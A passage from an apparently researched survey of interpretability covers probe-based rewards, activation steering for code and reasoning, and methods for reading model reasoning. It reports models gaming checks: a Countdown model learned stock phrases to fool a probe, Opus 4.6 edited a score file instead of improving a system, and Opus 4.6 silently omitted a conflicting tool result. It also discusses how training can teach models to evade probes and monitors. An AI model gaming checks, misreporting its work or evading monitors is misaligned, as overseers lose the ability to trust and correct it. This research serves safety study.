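Goodfire also notes that the probes still work on the trained model. The probe that flags hallucinations caught 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RLFR gave no reward for claims the probe missed, so training gave the model no incentive to hide its errors. When the corrections appeared in the answer, the share caught did fall, from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

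Before training, using the two probes that supplied the reward to choose the best of 32 candidates raised the share of properly handled hallucinations by 14 percentage points. After training, it raised the share by only 3 points. The trained model may have had less room for improvement, or the probes may have become worse at telling its good corrections from its bad ones. Reading the probes from the trained model gave the same result as reading them from the frozen copy. This is evidence that the trained model's activations were not disguised, but its text may still have misled the probes.

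Prasad and colleagues report no run in which the reward came from the model being trained instead of a frozen copy. Their results therefore show that training with a frozen copy can work, but not that it worked because of the frozen copy. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer.

### Two rewards that failed

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The students trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a program that checks every answer exactly to provide the reward. A linear probe read at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98, though misleading text fooled the probe. Picking the attempt the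 probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 55% to 67%, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the reward. They started one run from the model that had already trained with the checker and another from the version before that training:

| Starting model | Probe's score in training | Checker's score in training | Accuracy of first answer on new problems |
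|---|---|---|---|
| After training with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
| Before training with the checker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

The model from the second run had learned to write like a careful solver. All of its attempts contained at least three stock phrases suggesting orderly reasoning, such as "step by step" or "verified", compared with 15% of attempts by the model trained with the checker. In the checker-trained model's attempts, these phrases tended to appear with right answers (a correlation of 0.32), and the probe had apparently learned that association. After training on the probe, the correlation was 0.03. In one attempt, the model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then used the number 97 twice, which the rules forbid.

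This project also read the probe from a frozen copy, but Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy each round with the latest version of the trained model, while Goodfire never updated its copy. That difference may matter, although the probe could well have misjudged the same stock phrases even with a permanently frozen copy. Goodfire's model was also 24 times larger, its probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, and it had a separate check for vague text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them prevented this failure in RLFR.

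Yeung and Ramaswamy found it safer to multiply the probe's score by the checker's. A wrong answer then earns at most 0.1, however high the probe scores it. Accuracy did not collapse. It was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% from training with the checker alone, though a conservative test found no significant difference. But this design needs a cheap checker, which hallucination training lacks. Prasad and colleagues propose calling in an expensive judge only when a probe's confidence is low. That would not have helped in Countdown, where the probe was wrong with very high confidence, so a developer would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

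*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, an ICML 2026 study, describes a similar failure without any training. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. In Octo-Base, a model that controls robots, some SAE features tracked the stage of a task and were associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers used these features to choose between candidate movements in a simulator. The chosen movements scored far higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. This is a very small sample, but it gives no sign that a higher feature score led to better actions.

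### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers consider this kind of training dangerous, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Their main worry is that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deceptive reasoning, the model may learn to deceive in ways that the detector cannot find.

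The critics want to reserve interpretability for auditing. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a February 2026 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argued that training on activations leaves developers with nothing deeper to check. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still look for trouble in its chain of thought, and if they train on the chain of thought, they can still look at the activations. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any method that seems to work unless somebody proves that it hides the problem, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the method.

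In the post itself, Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Some properties may be much easier to specify in terms of activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also questions how much there is to lose, writing that "We don't have lie detectors that I trust".

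Nanda worries more about feeding a probe's score directly into the training calculation than about using it only as a reward, as RLFR does. The direct method provides exact information about how to change the model's activations to beat the probe. A reward provides less, though nobody knows how much safer that is. He is especially wary of repeatedly retraining the probe during training, because this could push the model towards activations that no probe can read.

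Goodfire hopes to go well beyond rewards and use interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model, then choose what it learns. In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes a model that trains on mathematics written in pirate speech and learns both. He wants it to learn only the mathematics. Simply blocking the directions that represent pirate speech fails because the model finds another way to represent the style. McGrath says other algorithms can keep the style out, and that the general principle is to avoid working against what the training data rewards.

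In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that this would work only if developers could interpret every component of what the model learns. Otherwise, the critic argued, the training pressure would move into the components they don't understand. Byrnes was more hopeful about the general idea. He argued that human compassion seems to depend on an internal reward that responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away, and that it doesn't wear off with age. But he thinks that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would make things worse, and that a theory of which ones are safe would probably look quite different from Goodfire's work.

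McGrath proposes addressing the auditing problem by training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, would guide training, while slower and more powerful ones would examine the finished model. He admits that this is hypothetical and that both sets may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, in which case training could make both unreliable.

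The risk that a model learns to fool the probe is easier to manage for hallucinations than for deception. Anyone can look up Babe Ruth's titles, so fact-checking will reveal the problem, as the checker did in Countdown. An auditor can't look up a model's hidden intentions, so if a lie detector stopped working, the model might simply seem to have stopped lying. RLFR's success with hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that training against a lie detector would be safe. Nanda lists two experiments that would help settle this: training a new probe on a model that has already trained against an old one, and testing whether other interpretability tools still work on that model.

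## Can steering make a model better at writing code?

The main reason to hope that steering could improve code is a feature for programming errors that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It fires on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it covers much more than misspellings. The researchers clamped it in three situations:

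| Code in the prompt | Feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| No bug | Clamped high | An invented error message |
| A bug | Clamped far below zero | The output the code would have produced without the bug |
| A bug, then ">>>", which marks a new line of code | Clamped far below zero | The code again, without the bug |

Turning the feature down seems to make the model continue as if the bug did not exist. In the second-to-last result, the steered prediction was wrong because the real program would not have produced that output. When the next thing to write is code, continuing this way happens to produce a clean copy, as in the last result. This looks like automatic debugging, but a programmer has to notice the bug.

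Templeton and colleagues call the rewriting result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. Sonnet also didn't need any new skill to correct a misspelled variable. If steering made it a better programmer, it would solve problems it previously got wrong and still solve the ones it got right.

### Adding an ability, drawing one out and choosing a style

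Suppose someone asks a model for a function that finds the shortest route through a network. Steering might make it write the function in C++ instead of Python, which is a choice of style. If the model has learned a suitable algorithm but often fails to handle an empty network, steering might bring out an ability it already has by making it check its work. If it has never learned such an algorithm, steering would have to add the ability.

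A fixed direction is poorly suited to adding abilities because it is the same for every problem. "Use C++" and "check your work" are useful whatever the function is meant to do, and the model's weights can supply the rest. An algorithm the model doesn't know is a long series of steps that depend on the input, and steering can't specify those steps by adding the same list of numbers to every activation. For much the same reason, steering can't supply a person's birthplace if the model doesn't know it.

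The way researchers obtain steering vectors also favours existing abilities. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text from which they computed the vector. The tasks included mentioning a given object, adopting a style and refusing requests, but not coding. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average when they used the activation just before the model responded to an instruction to show the behaviour, and 20% when they averaged activations over an answer that already showed it. The best vectors therefore come from a model that is about to show the behaviour, so it must already be able to do so.

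Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested how far a model separates the choices involved in writing a program. Their hypothesis is that, after the model reads a request, its internal state is roughly a sum:

state ≈ shared part + function + language + strategy

The function is what the program computes, and the strategy is either recursion (a function that calls itself) or iteration (a loop). To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into one for their product, the researchers added the average difference between the model's states for those two tasks in other programming languages. They then blocked the model's attention to the original request, so the program had to come from the edited state. They edited the stored values that attention reads rather than the residual stream, but the arithmetic is the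 same as for a steering vector.

The researchers could change the function and the language separately. They could also start from a prompt that named neither, apply both edits and get a working program that passed six tests. Applying the strategy as a third edit was much harder. The edits worked in three of the strongest coding models they screened, including Gemma 4 31B, but not in Pythia 6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

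All of these edits selected among abilities the models already had, because Christensen and colleagues used only four tasks, all of which the models could solve without steering. To teach a model functions they had invented, they fine-tuned it on Python examples. The model could then also use those functions in languages not in the examples.

### Languages and libraries

Steering works most reliably for choosing a style. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for five pairs of alternatives, such as Python and C++ or the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests that named neither alternative. Without steering, the models nearly always chose the more common option, such as Python.

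The paper presents its success rates only in charts. According to the paper, steering often almost completely determined which language or library CodeGemma 7B used. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was similarly easy to steer, though more easily towards common options than rare ones, and Llama 3.1 8B responded less strongly. Steering often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option, so a developer using a steered coding tool could ask for one library and get another.

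Stronger steering increased the share of programs that used the target library, but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete. The researchers had another model judge which language or library each program used and did not check whether the programs worked. They also did not compare steering with simply asking the model to use the library, which is usually easier.

### Bugs fixed and working code broken

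Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that could make code correct in general. They ran Gemma 2 2B on problems from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python exercises, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They then turned up the SAE feature whose firing rate before correct programs most exceeded its rate before incorrect ones.

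Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs. In one case, the model had been asked to count how often each character occurs in a piece of text. Its original program gave every character a count of zero, while the steered one counted them properly. But steering also broke 14.66% of the programs that had been correct. The unsteered model solved 29.9% of the problems, so for every 1,000 problems:

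fixed = 4.04% of 701 ≈ 28

broken = 14.66% of 299 ≈ 44

The share of problems solved would fall from 29.9% to about 28.3%. If steering fixed and broke programs at the same rates in other models, it would help only those that solved fewer than about 22% of the problems, since better models have more working code to break. Gentler steering might improve the trade-off, because Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that fixed the most programs without considering how many it broke.

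The feature may not represent correctness. The tokens it most directly promotes are spaces, tabs and the marks that begin comments. When the researchers altered the model's weights to remove the feature, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, and many were reduced to comments or nothing. Removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. A feature that mainly helped the model start writing code, whether right or wrong, would produce the same result.

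If tests are available when the model is in use, a system could keep every program that passes and try steering only on those that fail. That would fix the 28 programs without breaking the 44, but it might work no better than asking the model for a second attempt. Tahimic and Cheng did not compare the two.

### Security

Steering has done better at a narrower kind of code quality, which is security. Models often write programs that work but could be exploited by an attacker. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) generated several answers to the same request with Llama 3.1 8B and sorted them into safe and vulnerable using CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses. They computed the average difference in activations between the two groups and steered with it at the attention heads whose removal most reduced the model's preference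 for the safe version.

Steering towards safety alone made the code less correct for four of the five weaknesses they studied. They therefore added another direction, the difference between correct and incorrect programs that were all safe, at its own set of heads. The combined method, DuoSteer, gave these results on 51 to 70 requests per weakness:

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs |
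|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in a web page) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection (the program runs text supplied by an attacker) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Poor certificate checks (a false website passes as genuine) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
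| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data can run hidden code) | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

Correctness rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but the change ranged from a loss of 11.5 to a gain of 35.3. Steering worked best on unsafe deserialisation, which can usually be fixed by replacing a dangerous function with a safe one. For path traversal, more than half of the training pairs showed no clear kind of repair, and no setting of the head-steering methods balanced safety and correctness better than leaving the model alone. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a study of steering towards safer cryptographic code, notes that it is unclear how well security steering transfers from one kind of vulnerability to another.

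These figures are somewhat inflated because Yan and Yao chose the settings for each weakness on the same requests they used to measure the results. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five weaknesses. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the programs were correct. Unit tests covered three weaknesses, and their results moved in the same direction as GPT-4.1's verdicts.

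Steering also worked better than the alternatives tested. Adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt made the code less correct for all five weaknesses, and fine-tuning on 5,000 safe and correct programs made it less correct for four of them. Steering still drew on an ability the model already had, since the safe examples were programs the model itself had written in response to the same requests that produced the vulnerable ones.

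### Strategies for reasoning

Steering might also improve a model's code by making it plan, reread the problem or check its answer. The best evidence on these strategies comes from mathematics and science. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters towards five strategies, including planning, backtracking and checking a result by another method.

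To find features that produce a given strategy, the researchers calculated which words each feature directly promotes. They kept a feature if the ten words it promotes most included at least two typical of the strategy, such as "another" and "approach" for checking by another method. This eliminated more than 99% of the 65,536 features. They then steered with each remaining feature on a small set of problems and kept the ones that most reliably produced the strategy, regardless of their labels.

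The features controlled the strategies well. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, other models judged that steering with them had increased the use of the target strategy in 76% of cases. The figure was 62% for ordinary steering vectors and 43% for instructions inserted into the reasoning.

Fang and colleagues then tested whether this control could correct mistakes. They collected wrong answers, added the word "wait" to make the model keep reasoning, and used a small trained network to pick a feature to steer with. The share of wrong answers corrected was:

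| Model and test | Asked to reflect and try again | Made to continue | Made to continue, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 14% | 21% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 7% | 5% | 12% |

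Steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than simply continuing did, but most answers were already right, so overall accuracy would rise much less. R1-Llama-8B gave 495 wrong answers in 4,000 attempts at MATH500. Correcting 33% of them instead of 21% would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, which gave only 141 wrong answers, the gain would be about 0.2 points.

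The experiment also left out right answers, which steering might spoil. In normal use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. If steering spoiled 1.7% more of R1-Llama's right answers on MATH500 than simply continuing did, its advantage would disappear.

Steering can change how a model reasons without making its reasoning better. When Goodfire turned up a division feature in DeepSeek R1 as it worked out 1024 times 2, the model divided instead of multiplying. Turning up a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened its thinking about the meaning of life. Goodfire reported no improvement in accuracy or coding. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* showed that vectors could make two smaller DeepSeek models backtrack, express uncertainty or try examples more or less often. When Fang and colleagues suppressed the checking of results by another method,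 the reasoning became 14% shorter, but the model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead of 14.

### Steering a base model to reason

The largest gains from steering come from an experiment that used a trained reasoning model as a guide. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, paired base models, which have had no special training in reasoning, with "thinking" models made from them by further training. The two models work together as follows:

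1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system writes that token.
2. If they disagree, a very small SAE reads the thinking model's activation and identifies the kind of step it is taking, such as checking a result. The SAEs had only 5 to 15 features.
3. The system adds a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the next token.

The researchers had trained these vectors to make the base model's predictions resemble the thinking model's. They measured the result as a share of the gap between the two models:

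gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

The average was 76% for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, even though steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The average was about 11% for five models trained wholly or partly by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation can teach it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation might instead reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

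The choice of vectors matters, because replacing them with random directions of the same length made two of the steered models worse than the unsteered base models. But small models and easy problems raise the 76% average considerably. On the two harder sets of mathematics problems, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap. The method also requires running the thinking model at the same time, so anyone who can use the method could use the thinking model instead.

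*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, cites earlier evidence that trained steering vectors can match fully fine-tuned models. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning largely draws out abilities the model already has. It also makes the distinction between steering and training less sharp, because a vector can store the result of training. But the improvement still depends on training to find the right vector, and computing the average difference between two sets of examples does not replace that training.

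### Compared with training on tests

Models have become better at code mainly through training, especially reinforcement learning in which tests check each program the model writes. The resulting changes to the weights can make the model behave differently on different problems. A fixed steering direction is not adjusted in response to test results, and it applies the same change on every problem.

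None of these studies steers a model and also trains the same model on code tests. The closest comparisons come from the following results, where the first line uses the estimate above:

| Change | Model | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a correctness feature | Gemma 2 2B | MBPP | 29.9% → about 28.3% |
| Training to follow instructions | Gemma 2 2B | MBPP | 29.9% → 38.4% |
| Best steering direction tested | Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 81.4% → 84.3% |
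| Steering guided by a thinking model | Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 61.1% → 81.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 61.1% → 95.8% |

In the Countdown project, training with a program that checked every answer raised accuracy from 29% to 55%. Steering along a probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

The Qwen3-8B result comes from *RealControlBench*, in which Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several steering methods on three models. They computed the directions from the difference between GPT-5.1's correct solutions and each model's own attempts. On 280 MATH500 problems, the three models solved 8, 9 and 2 more with their best steering method than without steering. SAE steering was tested only on Gemma 2 9B, which solved 2 fewer problems with it than without steering.

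The gains often failed to carry over to other tests. One method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 3 to 8 out of 30 problems, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 2 to 1. Coding agents also have to use tools over many turns. The best steered model succeeded in only 10.5% of conversations testing this, compared with 8.3% without steering and 9.5% with a prompt.

Developers can adjust steering or switch it off without retraining the model. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects SAE features whose strength while the model writes correlates with success on a task, then tests whether turning them up helps. It reports accuracy comparable to fine-tuning, with fewer unintended losses.

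### Flagging likely bugs

A feature that can't fix a program might still show which programs need attention. A false alarm then costs a reviewer some time instead of breaking working code. Tahimic and Cheng report that their best error-predicting feature, read before Gemma began to write, has an F1 score of 0.821:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, was 0.703, and its recall, the share of wrong programs that get flagged, was 0.985. Flagging every program would score about the same, because about 70% of the programs were wrong. It would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The AUROC, which a detector cannot raise by flagging everything, was only about 0.6.

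The high base rate of errors also affects two of the paper's other conclusions. Tahimic and Cheng found that features predict incorrect code much better than correct code, for which the F1 was 0.504. But labelling every program correct would score about 0.46, so most of the gap between the two F1 scores reflects how rare correct programs were. They also suggest steering only when the error feature flags a program, to spare correct ones. At the reported precision and recall, the feature would also flag about 98% of correct programs, so steering would break nearly as many of them as it would if applied to every program.

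*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) is better controlled. It compares buggy Java functions with their repaired versions, selects the SAE features that differ most between them, and trains a simple classifier on those features. Because both versions do the same job, the classifier is less likely to learn which topics tend to produce bugs instead of what a bug looks like.

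Probes may work better for specific weaknesses. Yan and Yao's probes distinguished safe from vulnerable programs with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the weakness. However, the probes were trained on CodeQL's labels and used activations averaged over a finished program, which CodeQL could scan directly. Probe accuracy also didn't help identify which attention heads to steer. Among the 256 heads where probes were most accurate, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the head's effect on the model's preference for safe code.

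## How can anyone tell what a model was thinking?

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

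"What was it thinking?" can mean at least three things here, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Question | In this case | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which information was present? | Did the model represent the tool's answer, or the conflict with its own? | Active features, probes, activation oracles, the J-lens, natural language autoencoders |
| Which information caused the output? | Did 491 come from a calculation of the model's own? | Attribution graphs, changing the activations |
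| What would the model have done if the facts had been different? | Would it have reported the tool's number if it could not do the sum itself? | Running the model again with a changed prompt |

Information can be present in a model without affecting its output. When a model named the colour of grass, a "green" feature connected to hexadecimal colour codes was active, but suppressing it changed nothing. Information can also contribute to an answer even when removing it would not change that answer. If the tool had returned 491, the model's own calculation and the tool's output would both have supported the answer, and removing either one alone might have had no effect.

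### The chain of thought

The chain of thought is the most accessible evidence, because reading it requires no access to the model's activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and could stop working if developers change how they train models.

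The value of a model's written reasoning depends on its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what caused the output. According to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave answers that did not match their written reasoning. The reasoning was more faithful in smaller models and on harder tasks.

A likely explanation is that a model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation. When the layers are enough, the model may already have its answer before it writes any reasoning, and the text can be an explanation made up afterward. More capable models can solve more problems within their layers, so their written reasoning should become less informative.

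OpenAI has studied this by measuring how much a model can solve without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* was less reassuring, finding that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Models that start out better at predicting text, and models with certain architectural changes, can also solve more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought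 monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

Reports on the newest models fit this forecast. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

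Written reasoning can also become hard to understand. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read a great many chains of thought from leading models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports from a podcast interview with him that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become far more common during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that these words keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. If a user asks the model why it keeps writing "illusions", it denies having used the word.

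Training may be able to restore some of the monitorability that other training removes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. They tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable through other training, and monitorability improved in all three. However, reasoning can help predict an output and still leave out part of what caused it.

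### Active features

Internal methods start from the model's activations. The simplest is to list the SAE features active at a token. In the arithmetic case, features for "ends in 91" fired across the original problem and a feature for "ends in 92" fired on the tool's output, so both answers were present in the activations.

The list does not show which answer the model used, and it leaves out any concept the SAE has no feature for. Probes have a similar limit, since they can detect information that the model encodes but never uses.

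### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates which features caused a particular output. Researchers record the features that were active while the model produced it, then use gradients to estimate how much each feature affected later features and the output itself. The effect of feature A on B, which can be a later feature or the score of a possible answer, is roughly

effect ≈ f_A × (d_A · g_B)

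where f_A is the strength of A, d_A is its direction and g_B is the gradient of B, as in Duan's forecasts of side effects. The graph shows the largest effects as arrows.

Suppose the feature "ends in 91" has a strength of 4, and each unit raises the score of 491 relative to 492 by 1.5, for an effect of +6. If the feature "ends in 92" has a strength of 5, and each unit lowers that relative score by 0.8, its effect is −4. The model would favour 491, although the feature for 92 is more active.

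In the actual graph, the feature for 91 came from a calculation the model made while reading the question, before it used the tool. When it wrote its final answer, the model attended to both its own result and the tool's output, but more strongly to its own result. This is good evidence about what caused the answer, but learning what the model would do with a sum it could not work out without the tool would require testing it on one.

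Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of their prompts. Gradients also describe the effect of small changes, which can differ from the effect of removing a feature entirely. Researchers therefore test a graph by suppressing or strengthening the features it identifies, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Haiku's false answer about Karpathy.

### Activation oracles

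An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, a user can ask the oracle whether the other model was aware that someone was testing it.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose content they already know. They can, for example, instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics and record its activations during the conversation. The oracle is then given an activation and a question about the model's behaviour, and is trained to give the answer that the instruction implies. Researchers can't produce such examples for information they don't know how to identify, so they have to hope that the oracle generalises to new kinds of question.

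Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Leading questions can make this worse. If an investigator asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without finding evidence of that in the activation. The researchers used a basic training recipe with one narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

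### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that produces a list of words instead of answering a question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, borrows its title from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models by searching for the concepts that a model could put into words.

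Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation at some layer. The Jacobian, ∂h_final / ∂h, describes how the activations at the last layer, for this token and later ones, would respond to a small change in h. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts to find what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts. W_U is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for the next token. The norm function standardises the length of its input, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

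When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top result was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Only 49 appeared in the answer.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these concepts by swapping one for another. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it, and the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. The researchers measured how far each activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant". When they exchanged the two values and left the rest of each activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

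Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test applied the same swap, such as France for China, to different questions about a country, including its capital and language. These swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

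Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these word directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers built directions for unspoken concepts such as "spider" without using the lens, then split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. Most of the information about a concept therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

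A word that appears in the lens may have no effect on the task. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Researchers tested its effect by swapping it for "French". The swap changed Claude's answer when they asked which language the passage was in. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish despite the swap.

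The lens can help explain suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". This suggests that the model represented its action as manipulation, but a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. The same word might appear if the model were reading about manipulation by someone else, just as the feature for internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on Lambert's quandary.

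The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. They add that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, the way continuing a passage in Spanish does.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, and to give many false positives and miss important things. In October 2026, Anthropic described a new version, the J++ lens, which finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. It groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and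 mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. One step of training works as follows:

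1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token.
2. They insert h into a fixed prompt, in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an activation, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring AR(z) closer to h, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

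The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

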